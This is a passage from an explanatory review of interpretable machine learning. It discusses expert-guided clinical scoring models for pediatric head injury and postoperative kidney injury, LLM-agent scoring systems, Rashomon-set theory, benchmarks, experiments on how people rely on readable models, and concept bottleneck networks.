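4. The program takes the questions in the model one at a time and tries to replace each with a better one. It keeps a replacement if the AUC on validation patients goes up.

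The finished model needs no AI, because a clinician can answer the questions at the bedside.

The first test was to predict which children with a head injury have a traumatic brain injury. Doctors have to decide which of these children need a CT scan, and radiation from the scan can cause cancer. The team had one pediatric emergency doctor, one clinical data analyst and three data scientists. They sampled 400 children with a brain injury and 400 without from the Oakland and Mission Bay emergency departments in California, and asked for a model that uses five questions.

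| Round | Some of the questions in the model | AUC | What the team objected to | What they changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loss of consciousness, brain bleed, whether the note mentions a coma score | 0.92 | Some children already had a diagnosis, and one question was about the note instead of the child | Removed children with earlier scan results and required questions about the patient |
| 2 | Loss of consciousness, normal coma score at age 2 or over, convulsions | 0.90 | A normal coma score raised the predicted risk | Accepted a question only if its effect had the expected direction |
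| 3 | Loss of consciousness, history of mild brain injury, vision changes | 0.90 | The AUC was 0.93 at Oakland but 0.71 at Mission Bay | Gave the two campuses equal weight |
| 4 | Loss of consciousness, altered mental status, headache, head trauma, normal gait | 0.91 | – | – |

The most important correction came after the first round. The researchers had tried to keep the diagnosis out of the data by using only notes written before the child's scan, or the part of the doctor's note that covers history and examination. But doctors usually learn of a brain bleed from a scan, so the team became suspicious when it appeared in the model. They found that many children had come from other hospitals, where a scan had already found the injury, so the model was partly relying on diagnoses already recorded in the notes. Correcting this improved the model, even though its score fell from 0.92 to 0.90.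 The two scores come from different groups of children, so the difference between them does not measure the size of the leak.

The campus problem was different, because every question in the third model seemed reasonable. Oakland had three times as many patients in the data, and loss of consciousness separated injured from uninjured children much better there than at Mission Bay. The team found this difference plausible, since Oakland is a trauma center that receives more serious cases. Weighting the two campuses equally makes each child from Mission Bay count about three times as much in the fitting as one from Oakland. With this weighting, the AUC rose to 0.80 at Mission Bay and stayed at 0.93 at Oakland.

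In the final model, loss of consciousness multiplies the odds of a brain injury by 4.9, and altered mental status multiplies them by 2.1. Head trauma multiplies them by only 1.08, and 95% of the notes mention it. The team was surprised that a model for head injuries included a question about head trauma, so they looked at the individual answers. The 5% of notes that didn't mention it included those of children whose injury nobody had witnessed and who had no reliable history. These cases explain why the question is in the model, but they are a weak reason to keep it, and a team that wanted a shorter score could probably leave it out.

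### Comparison with an existing rule and a one-time list

Feng and colleagues compare this model with PECARN, the rule doctors use most widely to decide which children need a scan. When a language model applied PECARN to the same notes, the AUC was 0.75. To imitate a single brainstorming session with an expert, they also fitted a model to an unrevised list of risk factors. That model had an AUC of 0.88.

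The gap between AUCs of 0.75 and 0.91 exaggerates the new model's advantage over PECARN. PECARN identified 94.2% of the injured children and correctly cleared 55.6% of the others. The AUC of a yes-or-no test is the average of these two figures, here 0.749, so the comparison seems to have treated PECARN as such a test. Scored that way, PECARN could not raise its AUC by ranking children within each group, as the new model could. PECARN's designers also wanted to miss as few injuries as possible, and intended doctors to use it while examining a child.

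A fairer comparison sets each model's cutoff so that it catches about 90% of injuries. At those cutoffs, the final model correctly cleared 80.7% of uninjured children and the one-time list 64.2%. The share cleared rose with every round, from 48.1% to 61.5%, 74.9% and 80.7%, even though the AUC barely changed. But the 95% intervals are wide, from 54.5% to 88.3% for the final model and from 0% to 88.4% for the list.

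The researchers combined the factors that PECARN's developers had considered with suggestions from OpenEvidence, an AI tool for doctors, so the list was also not really an expert's. The result supports revising a model over several rounds, but it cannot show how well a clinician's own list would have done.

### Kidney injury after surgery

The second test was to predict which adults would have acute kidney injury within a week of general surgery, based on the anesthesiologist's notes from before the operation. The data covered 800 patients with the injury and 800 without. The model used ten questions, and an anesthesiologist, a data analyst and two data scientists reviewed it.

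The first model had an AUC of 0.60. The team noticed that it contained only patient characteristics, such as diabetes, although the type of surgery often matters more. The second round added surgical factors, and the AUC rose to 0.70. The team then worried that two clinicians might answer a vague question such as "high-risk surgery" differently, so they asked for examples in each question. The question about high-risk surgery, for instance, now listed major abdominal surgery or an expected blood loss of more than 500 mL. The third model reached an AUC of 0.73.

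The anesthesiologist also suspected that the medicines patients take at home would be predictive, so the agent considered them in the third round, but none of the ten final questions is mainly about home medicines. The method usefully treats an expert's suggestion as a candidate that can be rejected if the data don't support it, whereas an edit to a curve takes effect regardless.

The researchers also tested the models from all three rounds on patients from a later period, April to December 2024, and found AUCs of 0.61, 0.77 and 0.76. The large gain from adding surgery held up, but the smaller one from precise wording did not. Precise questions may still help different clinicians reach the same answer, but the study did not test this with clinicians. A one-time list of 30 factors had an AUC of 0.70 on the original patients, the same as the second round, and 0.67 on the later ones. The results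 on the later patients are the paper's best evidence for revising a model in rounds.

### Repeated use of the test data

The head-injury results are less secure because the team, though it did not train on the test patients, could see how each model did on them before deciding what to change and when to stop. Between rounds, the team reviewed a web page that showed the model's questions, the language model's answers, the patients the model got wrong and its performance on the held-out test set.

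Suppose four versions of a model are equally good and each measured AUC has an independent error of about 0.02. On average, the one with the highest measured AUC will look about 0.02 better than it is, which is as large as any difference between the four rounds on head injuries. The inflation is probably modest here, since the team made only a few changes and had clinical reasons for most of them. But it grows with the number of rounds, and an agent that ran hundreds of rounds with the same feedback could raise a model's test score a great deal without improving the model.

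The result for Mission Bay needs the most caution. The team saw a low AUC for one small group, made a change aimed at that group, and saw a higher AUC. For illustration, if the test set had 20 injured and 20 uninjured children from Mission Bay, an AUC of 0.75 would have a standard error of about 0.08, nearly as large as the gain from 0.71 to 0.80. The error in the difference would be smaller if both models were tested on the same children. An AUC that is low partly by chance also tends to rise when the model changes, even if the change isn't aimed at that group. Giving the campuses equal weight makes sense anyway, but confirming the size of the improvement would require data from new Mission Bay patients.

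The psychiatric clinic could avoid this problem the same way it would with the browsing tool, by setting aside some records until the model is final. If the model does badly on those records and the clinic revises it again, the clinic needs new records for the next test.

Even so, the first model would have done very well on sealed records from the same two emergency departments, because those records would have contained the same diagnoses from other hospitals. In the study of intensive care patients, performance on the ordinary held-out data also favored keeping the disputed rules. Records from a later period or another hospital would again be a harder test.

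### What the experts contributed

The paper on HACHI credits the whole team with the improvements, so it is hard to tell how much clinical expertise added. The doubts about brain bleeds and the missing surgical factors clearly depended on medical knowledge. Comparing performance across campuses is a routine check for a data scientist, although a clinician would be better able to explain the difference. When the team objected to the effect of a normal coma score, the data scientists proposed the solution, and a language model supplied the expected direction of each effect.

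Part of the rise from 0.60 to 0.70 also came from lifting restrictions the researchers themselves had set. The kidney model left out surgery in the first round because the default instructions told the agent to consider only patients.

The study also had no comparison team working through the same number of rounds on the same data without clinicians, so it can't isolate the clinicians' contribution. Some rounds changed several things at once, which makes it hard to tell which change helped. The agent's choices vary from run to run, so some of the differences could be due to chance. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that another team might not have achieved similar results. Still, the team spent only one to two hours on each round, or at most eight hours for the head-injury model, and finding the leaked diagnoses alone probably justified that time.

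### When experts are wrong or disagree

Experts can make a model worse even when they know the subject well. In the pneumonia project, doctors had divided age and the other continuous inputs into clinically meaningful ranges, such as 55–63 and 64–68. When Caruana and colleagues trained their model on these ranges instead of the original values, the AUC fell by about 0.01. The doctors could explain the asthma effect, but the data were a better guide to where risk starts to rise. It makes sense to ask experts about the direction and cause of an effect, and to be more skeptical when they specify its exact shape.

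Experts may also disagree. Wang and colleagues gave seven data scientists a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. It predicted that applicants with almost no debt were less likely to repay than those with a little more. Five of the seven thought this made sense, because people without debt may have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five removed the effect anyway. One wanted a simpler relationship and expected other inputs to capture borrowing experience, and the other did not want to penalize people for having no debt. A third kept the effect, and a fourth was uncomfortable changing it without asking finance experts.

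The wish not to punish people is a judgment about fairness that data cannot refute, and a lender may well act on it. But the record of edits should show whether a pattern was removed because it is false or because the lender chose not to use a true pattern, since new data can test only the first reason. Wang and colleagues warn that their tool cannot prevent users from overfitting a model, adding harmful bias or manipulating it deliberately.

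One participant thought retraining a model until it learned the expected patterns was more objective than editing it by hand, and already selected models this way at work. An algorithm has at least fitted each of these models to the data. But the expectations still come from a person, and if they are wrong, rejecting models until one matches them leads to the same error as drawing the curve by hand.

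A few habits from these studies would help the psychiatric clinic. Two psychiatrists can rate the model's rules separately, before seeing the relapse rates. Where both disagree with the data, the clinic can look for a cause that the records can confirm, as the researchers did with breathing tubes. If nobody finds one, the clinic can still make a cautious edit, but it should record that the edit is based on opinion and check it once new patients' outcomes are known.

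### Language models as reviewers

Experts have little time, so it would help if language models could do some of the reviewing. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* introduces AgentScore, which uses three language-model agents. The first proposes yes-or-no rules, such as a lab value above a threshold. A program keeps a rule only if it has an AUC of at least 0.60 by itself and isn't too similar to a rule already accepted. The second agent then rejects rules that make no clinical sense. The third combines at most six of the remaining rules into a checklist with one point per rule, and revises the checklist after seeing how well it predicts. The agents see summary statistics but no individual patient's records.

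The method averaged an AUC of 0.71 on eight prediction tasks, compared with 0.59 when a language model wrote the checklist without the program's checks. Without the revisions, the method averaged 0.69, so most of the benefit came from testing the language model's ideas against data. Ordinary logistic regression averaged 0.72, so the simpler checklists lost little accuracy.

These figures are more trustworthy than those for the head-injury model because the researchers used separate patients for the revisions and for the final test. They also trained a checklist on British patients with cystic fibrosis and tested it on Canadian patients, whose deaths it predicted better than the existing guidelines for lung transplants did.

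The evidence on clinical judgment is more limited. Eighteen clinicians compared four of the checklists with scores from an existing optimizer, FasterRisk, assuming that both predicted equally well. They found the checklists closer to the reasoning in guidelines 85% of the time. This suggests that language models can produce rules that look sensible to clinicians, but nobody asked them to find errors. The paper's main comparison also includes no version without the agent that rejects implausible rules, so it is unclear whether that agent improves anything.

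A plausibility check would probably not have caught the leaked diagnoses. A brain bleed is a good clinical reason to expect a brain injury, so a reviewer who knows only medicine would approve the question. The team became suspicious because they knew when doctors learn of a bleed, and they then had to find out how these children had reached the hospital. A language model could be told to ask when each piece of information becomes available, but someone with access to the records would still have to answer. By contrast, HACHI already uses a language model to judge whether an effect has the expected direction, which requires only general medical knowledge.

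The clinic could divide the work in the same way. A language model could go through a few hundred candidate rules and mark those with surprising effects. The psychiatrists would then spend their time on questions about their own records, such as whether staff enter the code for a hospital stay before or after a relapse.

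## Effects on predictive accuracy and on people's decisions

Dropping the disputed rules made the intensive care model worse on its original patients and better on later ones. Whether such a change improves a model therefore depends on what the team measures. Accuracy is easiest to measure on new cases from the same source as the training data, but it can be quite different at other places and later times. The team also needs to know whether people make better decisions with the model, because staff may ignore accurate predictions or act on harmful wrong ones.

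### How much accuracy each route can lose

In selection, the tolerance limits how much accuracy the team can give up on the data it uses to choose, however strongly the clinic prefers readable trees. But this limit is relative to the best candidate, which may be much less accurate than the best possible model. Suppose the clinic's best tree is 80% accurate, the tolerance is one percentage point, and boosted trees could reach 86% on the same records. A tree within the tolerance could then be up to seven points less accurate than the boosted trees. On new patients, the gap between two candidates can also exceed one point, because measured accuracy depends partly on chance.

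Design has no such limit, because the experts settle the concepts and the form of the model before anyone knows how accurate the best model within those choices will be. In the restaurant reviews described earlier, the concept model was about 16 percentage points less accurate than a random forest. But design can produce a gain that selection cannot, as the questions about surgery did for the kidney injury model.

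Either team can train a strong black box on the same data to estimate how much accuracy its interpretable model loses. Rudin and colleagues recommend starting with such a baseline and then trying to match it with modern interpretable algorithms. A clinic that designs its model could decide in advance to accept a model at most two points below the baseline, and go back to the experts if the fitted model does worse. This limit would be similar to the tolerance used in selection, although the clinic might find that no model consistent with the experts' choices meets it.

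### Why simple and accurate models often exist

A team would like to know whether an accurate simple model exists before spending weeks looking for one. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) argues that such a model probably exists if the Rashomon set is large.

The analysis involves a large class of complicated models that contains a smaller class of simple ones. For instance, the large class might be all linear models, and the small class all scoring systems with a few whole-number points. The distance between two models is how much their predictions differ. The main assumption is that every good complicated model has a simple model within some small distance δ.

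The next step is to pack the Rashomon set with balls. A ball is the group of all models within distance δ of the one at its center. If the centers are more than 2δ apart, the balls don't overlap. By assumption each ball contains a simple model, and these must all be different models, so:

> number of simple models in the Rashomon set ≥ number of separate balls of radius δ that fit inside it

Suppose the models lie along a line, the good ones occupy a stretch of length 1, and δ is 0.1. Four intervals of length 0.2 fit into that stretch with gaps between them, so it contains at least four simple models. Only two such intervals fit into a stretch of length 0.5, so the argument guarantees only two simple models there. None fits into a stretch of length 0.15, so the argument doesn't guarantee a simple model there, although there may still be one.

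The theorem also requires that models with similar predictions have similar errors. This always holds if distance means the share of patients on whom two models disagree, because models that disagree on 1% of patients can't differ in accuracy by more than one percentage point. With other measures of loss, a simple model's predictions could be very close to a good model's and still do much worse.

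The main assumption is harder to satisfy. If the simple models are clustered in one part of the large class, even a big Rashomon set may contain none of them. Rudin and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for trees, since shallow trees can approximate deeper ones. They also point out that any set of boosted trees is equivalent to a single deeper tree. But that tree could be very deep, so the equivalence alone does not show that a readable tree can approximate the boosted trees.

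The argument is less reassuring for design, because the experts' choices can make the readable models less similar to the accurate ones. A model restricted to service, ambiance and food texture is probably not close to any of the best models of restaurant ratings. "Simple" here also means only that a model belongs to a smaller class, which does not guarantee that nurses can follow it.

Measuring the Rashomon set of a large class is usually impractical, but Semenova and colleagues suggest an indirect sign. If several standard algorithms perform about equally well without overfitting, the set may be large, and the search for an interpretable model is more likely to succeed. The FICO credit data fit this description. A clinic could run the same check before asking its psychiatrists for their time. Similar scores would not show that the clinic had reached the limit of what can be predicted, because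 the same poor inputs may be limiting all the algorithms.

### Why noisy outcomes favor simple models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, try to explain why Rashomon sets are so often large for data about people. Their explanation starts with noise in the outcomes and has four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's errors more variable. Suppose a tree is wrong about 10% of patients, and then 20% of the recorded outcomes flip at random. Its error rate becomes 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 26%. The variance of its error on a single patient rises from 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 to 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.192.
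2. With more variance, results on the training data are a poorer guide to results on new data.
3. Analysts notice this in cross-validation and switch to simpler models. The researchers imitated this by adding noise to four data sets and letting cross-validation choose the depth of a CART tree. The chosen depth fell as the noise increased.
4. In a simpler class, a larger share of the models is close to the best. The researchers confirmed this on 19 data sets, using trees of different depths and linear models with different numbers of inputs. Allowing more complexity adds some good models but many more bad ones.

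By the packing argument, the simpler class may then contain even simpler models that do about as well.

The second step relies on a formula for how far a good model's true error can exceed its training error:

> true error − training error ≤ (2 / 3n) × ln(r / q) + √((2σ² / n) × ln(r / q))

Here n is the number of training cases, r is the number of good models, σ² is the largest variance among them, and q is the chance that the limit does not hold. With 1,000 patients, 220 good models and q = 0.01, the noise in the example raises the limit from 4.9 to 6.9 percentage points.

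With 100,000 patients and the same noise, the formula gives a limit of only 0.6 points, so a team with that many records could probably fit a more complex model without overfitting. Noisy outcomes alone therefore don't guarantee that a small tree will match a black box.

Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for the theory comes mostly from experiments. In one, they flipped up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 data sets and used TreeFARMS to list every good decision tree of depth 4. On average, the number of good trees rose as they flipped more outcomes. But they flipped the outcomes at random, and real errors may be concentrated in certain groups of patients.

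Without noise, the Rashomon set can be tiny, as in Rudin and colleagues' example of outcomes that follow a complicated rule exactly. Images of handwritten digits are an exception because, although they have little noise, the digits look so different from one another that almost any algorithm can separate them.

### Benchmarks of interpretable models

The theory predicts that many algorithms will perform similarly on noisy data, and benchmarks can test this. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, from January 2026, tested nine methods for predicting a number on 137 real data sets and seven methods for predicting a yes-or-no outcome on 79. The researchers limited ordinary trees to a depth of 6 because deeper ones are hard to read.

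For predicting numbers, there was a clear ranking. The most accurate methods were explainable boosting machines, which are GAMs that can include interactions, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. Ordinary linear models were among the least accurate. The ranking also depended on the data:

| Data | Methods that did relatively well | Methods that did relatively badly |
|---|---|---|
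| One input closely tracks the outcome | All similar | – |
| Effects are far from straight lines | Symbolic regression, GAMs, trees | Linear models |
| Few cases | Symbolic regression | – |
| Many inputs | Symbolic regression, linear models | Prediction from the most similar past cases |

Symbolic regression performed worse relative to other methods as the number of cases grew, although it had enough computing time. The researchers think the rule for choosing among its formulas favored short ones too strongly. Selection can reduce accuracy in this way when the preference for simplicity stays fixed while the data could support a more detailed model.

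For yes-or-no outcomes, explainable boosting machines had a slight advantage and naive Bayes, a simple method based on probabilities, did poorly. The other methods' results overlapped too much for the researchers to rank them. The researchers also could not predict from a data set's characteristics which method would do best on it. The clinic wants to predict relapse, which is a yes-or-no outcome, so it has good reason to try several forms of model before committing to one.

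The benchmark also compared ordinary trees with trees from an algorithm that searches for the best balance of accuracy and size. The optimized trees were much smaller and only slightly less accurate, but they took about 100 times as long to train. Here the better algorithm mainly made the trees easier to read, whereas in Rudin's example of the 9-leaf and 16-leaf trees it also improved accuracy.

### Comparisons with black boxes

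A ranking of interpretable models can't show how much accuracy a team gives up by avoiding black boxes. In the 2019 paper, Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. The claim concerns structured data with meaningful inputs, where simple and complex models often perform about equally well once the team has prepared the data properly. Rudin attributes part of the apparent trade-off to unfair comparisons, such as testing a 1984 tree algorithm against a 2018 neural network.

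Older comparisons give this view some support. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) lists several. In one, simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a well-known collection of data sets. In others, logistic regression predicted abnormal fetal growth as well as random forests, boosting and neural networks did, and simple models were competitive in credit scoring.

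Even with these results, the remaining differences in accuracy can matter. If predictive power means the improvement over guessing, and the best model raises accuracy from 50% to 80%, a simple model with 90% of that power reaches 77%. The same paper also says that the move to machine learning happened largely because it considerably outperforms traditional models on many tasks. Molnar and colleagues recommend starting with simple models and accepting a complex one only if its gain is statistically significant and large enough to matter.

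More recent evidence also suggests an accuracy gap on some tabular data. In the tests in *Agentic-imodels*, the neural network TabPFN was the most accurate existing method. But an average over many data sets can hide large differences on a few of them, so a clinic can't infer from this result how much accuracy it would lose on its own records with an interpretable model.

The gap is clearest when the inputs are raw. A pixel or word means little by itself, but a neural network can learn useful combinations that nobody has named. Rudin attributes the success of complex networks in vision and language to the lack of noise, but the form of the inputs probably matters too. In the psychiatric records, the outcome was surely noisy, yet a random forest was more accurate than the model built from four concepts.

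The two sides disagree less than it may seem, because Rudin's claim applies after a team has found meaningful inputs, and finding them is much of the work in design. A clinic that already has inputs such as age, diagnosis and number of hospital stays can expect to lose little accuracy by choosing a readable model. A clinic that starts from a thousand detailed codes should expect to lose more at first, and should measure how much accuracy it regains by using the experts' concepts.

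### Accuracy at new places and later times

A model's accuracy at a second hospital depends on which patterns it uses, and the tolerance does not control which ones it uses. Suppose two trees are both 80% accurate at the clinic, where 70% of patients do not relapse. One relies on past hospital stays, and the other relies on a referral form that only this clinic uses. No patient at the second hospital has the form, so the second tree predicts "no relapse" for everyone there. If 30% of patients relapse there too, its accuracy falls to 70%, while the first tree may stay at 80%. A staff member who knows about the form could immediately point out this difference, which can't be seen in the clinic's records.

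Rudin's best-known experience of this kind comes from a project to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York City. The data included repair tickets typed by dispatchers, inspection reports and records of electrical cables from the late nineteenth century. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results and reworking the data improved performance much more, partly because the team found errors and false assumptions about how the data were produced. Rudin adds in the 2025 paper that boosting did no better than logistic regression, but that the team could show the logistic regression models to power engineers, whose comments helped it correct the data and refine the problem.

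This is a strong argument against judging the two routes only on benchmarks. A benchmark keeps the data fixed, so it doesn't measure the improvements experts can make by changing the data. But the story is one participant's account, and no second team worked on the same data without engineers. Rudin also doesn't say how large the gain from reworking the data was, so it can't be compared with the 1%. Some of that gain might have come from the time the team spent cleaning the data, which could have helped even without a readable model.

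Other studies test expert input more directly. Changes based on expert input improved predictions for patients from a later period in both the kidney model and the intensive care model. In both cases, the experts added something the original records lacked, such as a type of input or a reason to doubt a pattern. Expert input can also reduce accuracy, as the pneumonia doctors' age ranges did. Experts from one hospital may share its habits, so a clinic that plans to use its model elsewhere should ask someone there to review the inputs.

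The 2026 benchmark of interpretable models also tested the models under artificially changed conditions. For numerical outcomes, the researchers trained each model without one quarter of the range of outcomes and tested it on that quarter. For yes-or-no outcomes, they changed the share of positive cases by up to a factor of two. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression stayed near the top for numerical outcomes, but decision trees dropped in the ranking, probably because each leaf of a tree predicts an average of its training cases. For example, a tree trained without the highest quarter of a price range can only predict prices below that quarter.

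This test shows that the form of the model matters under some changes. The test is a poor substitute for a second hospital, where staff may record diagnoses or treat patients differently, and it involved no experts. In D'Amour's stress tests, versions with equal ordinary accuracy performed differently under new conditions, which is a closer parallel to the two trees above.

### Apartment prices and four experiments on decisions

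A readable model could improve decisions if people followed it when it was right and corrected it when it was wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people in total.

Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear model. The researchers randomly varied whether the model used two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and whether participants could see its weights. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. With one exception, described below, the researchers chose apartments for which the two models gave the same rounded prediction, so any difference between the groups came from how the model looked rather than how accurate it was.

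The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. After ten practice apartments, the others guessed what the model would predict for each of twelve more, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. The researchers calculated three quantities:

> simulation error = |model's prediction − person's guess of that prediction|
>
> deviation = |model's prediction − person's own estimate|
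>
> prediction error = |actual price − person's own estimate|

For example, suppose a person guesses that the model will predict $1.2 million, the model predicts $1.0 million, and the person's own estimate is $1.1 million. The simulation error is $200,000 and the deviation is $100,000. If the apartment sold for $1.3 million, the person's prediction error is $200,000.

People who could see the weights of the two-input model were best at simulating it, as the researchers had expected. But they did not follow it significantly more closely than people followed the hidden eight-input model. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference in how far people's predictions deviated from the model's, so a much larger effect is unlikely. On ordinary apartments, people with a model did better than people without one, but on average they would have done better still if they had accepted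 its predictions.

The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a mistake. Both had only one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other, which the researchers invented, had three. The models added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so their predictions were much too high. For the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who could not. For the one with two bathrooms, the two models gave different predictions, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they deviated from their model's prediction. However, people who saw the weights made worse estimates of that apartment's actual price. People with no model made better estimates than those who had one.

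A second experiment with 750 new participants used prices closer to the national average, in case New York prices had confused people. It produced nearly the same results. In both experiments, the visible eight-input model was the hardest to simulate and led to the largest prediction errors on ordinary apartments, though the researchers had not planned this comparison.

They suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartments. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they knew there would be a model, and could then revise their estimates. The researchers measured how far each person moved toward the model:

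> weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

A person who starts at $0.8 million, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1.0 million has a weight of 0.5. There was again no meaningful difference between the visible two-input model and the hidden eight-input one. People who could see the model's weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments, perhaps because they had already looked at the apartments carefully. The practice phase was also shorter, so this comparison across experiments is weaker evidence than a comparison within one experiment.

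In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave some participants a note that pointed out unusual apartments. People who saw the weights were again worse at correcting the model without the note, but the difference almost disappeared when they had it. This fits the idea that too much detail had made people overlook the extra bathrooms.

### What the experiments mean for the two routes

The study gives a reason for caution about using simulation tasks to select models, because the two-input model would have been selected this way but did not lead to better decisions.

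The experiment is weaker evidence about design, because Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues deliberately kept the predictions the same. An estate agent who reviewed the model before anyone used it might have objected that it added $350,000 for a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment, and the team could then have changed it. The participants could correct only their own estimates, not the model. They were also lay people recruited online, and a psychiatrist who knows the patients might notice more.

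The results also show why a team should not treat agreement with the model as a sign of good decisions. Suppose a tree classifies 80 of 100 patients correctly. If nurses follow 90% of its correct predictions and reject half of its wrong ones, they classify 72 + 10 = 82 patients correctly. If a new display persuades them to follow 95% of the tree's predictions, whether right or wrong, they agree with the tree more often but classify only 76 + 1 = 77 patients correctly, which is five more mistakes.

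### Later research on decisions

*Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) reviews later experiments and finds that explanations and interpretable models often, but not always, have little effect on decisions. Some people accept wrong recommendations, and others reject correct ones. Many participants pay little attention to explanations, and some become more confident after reading one with no useful information. Miller's evidence covers both post hoc explanations and interpretable models, so it can't show how much better or worse the interpretable models are.

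One remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the recommendation, much as in the third apartment experiment. Miller describes a study in which this and similar measures slightly reduced reliance on wrong recommendations. The measures did not significantly improve task performance, and participants liked them least.

Miller proposes a bigger change, in which the tool gives no recommendation and instead presents evidence for and against the options a person is considering. The approach is meant for important decisions that people have time to think about. A GAM could supply some of this evidence, because each curve shows how much one input raises or lowers the score. Before seeing the total, a psychiatrist could see that anxiety raises the relapse score and regular appointments lower it. Miller bases the proposal on research into how experts reason and does not test whether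 it leads to better decisions.

The null result of the 2025 experiment with bicycle rental models fits the same pattern. However, that experiment compared readable models with one another, and its participants gave business advice instead of making decisions about individual cases.

The clinic should therefore test staff decisions separately from the model's accuracy. It could give staff the records of past patients with known outcomes, and provide the model for only half of them. The records should include some patients the model gets wrong, to show whether staff can correct it. The clinic should also score the model alone, since staff who override it may do worse than if they had followed it.

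### The two routes on the same task

None of the studies described so far compared a selected model with a designed one, produced by separate teams from the same records, on both accuracy and people's decisions. The sleep apnea study comes closest on accuracy. Fitting many versions of the lasso and keeping those that met the doctors' requirements is a form of selection, whereas SLIM had the same requirements built into the fitting. But the two algorithms also differ in other ways, so the study can't isolate the effect of designing a model rather than selecting one.

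A direct comparison would need to give the design team and the selection team the same records and the same amount of expert time. The selection team could use that time to test candidates with nurses, and the design team could use it to define concepts and constraints. Researchers would then test both models on patients from another hospital and have new staff make decisions with each. If expert time differed, a design team with forty hours of a psychiatrist's help might beat a selection team with two hours only because it had learned more about the patients.

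## Both routes in neural networks

Images and text make both routes harder, because a single pixel or word means little by itself. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) point out in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* that pixels and words, unlike the columns of a table, lose information when they are reordered. Experts therefore can't review these inputs one at a time, and even a short decision tree that splits on the brightness of individual pixels would be useless.

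Neural networks handle such data by combining the inputs in many layers of small units, but people can't follow all the arithmetic. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) reports a user study in which simulating a neural network by hand sometimes took more than 30 minutes, and networks for images have millions of weights. Looking at single units often fails too, because networks tend to represent more features than they have units, which researchers call superposition. One unit then takes part in several unrelated concepts. Both routes therefore need something smaller than the whole network for people to judge.

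### Predicting through named concepts

For design, the best-known answer is the concept bottleneck model, a network that has to predict through named concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, build one by giving a layer of an ordinary network exactly one unit per concept and training each unit to match people's labels for that concept:

> ĉ = g(x)
>
> ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is the image, ĉ is the list of predicted concept values and ŷ is the final prediction. The model has the same two stages as the clinic's "has anxiety" model, except that g is a large network instead of a list of codes. A radiologist can check whether g is right about a particular x-ray but can't see how it reached its answer.

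The radiologist can also correct the network's mistakes. Suppose f calculates the severity of arthritis as 0.2 + 1.5 × (narrow joint space) + 1.0 × (bone spur), with invented weights. The network gives 0.2 for narrowing and 0.9 for a spur, so the severity is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.4. The radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and changes 0.9 to 0. The prediction falls to 0.5 without retraining the network.

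Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training the two parts. In independent training, f learns from the true concept values. In sequential training, it learns from the values that g predicts. Joint training fits both parts at once:

> minimize the sum over training cases of (error in ŷ) + λ × (total error in the concepts)

The constant λ determines how much the concepts matter relative to the final prediction. The researchers tested all three on 36,369 knee x-rays with 10 concepts and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts:

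| Training | X-rays: typical error in severity (0–3 scale) | Birds: share misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck models were no less accurate than the ordinary network on the x-rays and a few percentage points less accurate on the birds. Correcting two concepts per x-ray reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When the researchers changed the backgrounds behind the birds, the bottleneck models misidentified about 48% of the birds, compared with 63% for the ordinary network.

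Both tasks suit the method unusually well. Radiologists use these concepts to grade arthritis, so the concepts come close to defining the outcome, whereas no such list exists for psychiatric relapse. A program, not a radiologist, made the corrections in the arthritis experiment by looking up recorded values, most of which came from a single radiologist. For the birds, the researchers gave every member of a species the same concept values, so each correction revealed something about the answer. They call those results optimistic.

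The model for x-rays also used a small neural network for f. People could change a concept and see how the grade changed, but they couldn't read the rule connecting the concepts to the grade. A team that wants to read that rule needs a simple f, although corrections helped less when Koh and colleagues used a linear one.

### Leakage

A concept's value can carry information that its name does not, which is called leakage. Suppose the network gives 0.6 for a bone spur in a mildly arthritic knee and 0.9 for one in a severely arthritic knee. Both values correctly indicate a spur, so concept accuracy is perfect, but f can recover the severity from the difference between them. If a radiologist confirms the spur by entering 1, the extra information disappears and the prediction may get worse.

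*CBM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark from November 2026, measures leakage for each concept as

> leakage = max(0, (I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)) / H(y))

I(ĉ, y) is how much knowing the predicted concept value reduces uncertainty about the outcome, I(c, y) is the same quantity for the true value, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the outcome. If H(y) is 1 bit, and knowing the true value reduces it by 0.2 bits and knowing the predicted value by 0.5 bits, then leakage is 0.3.

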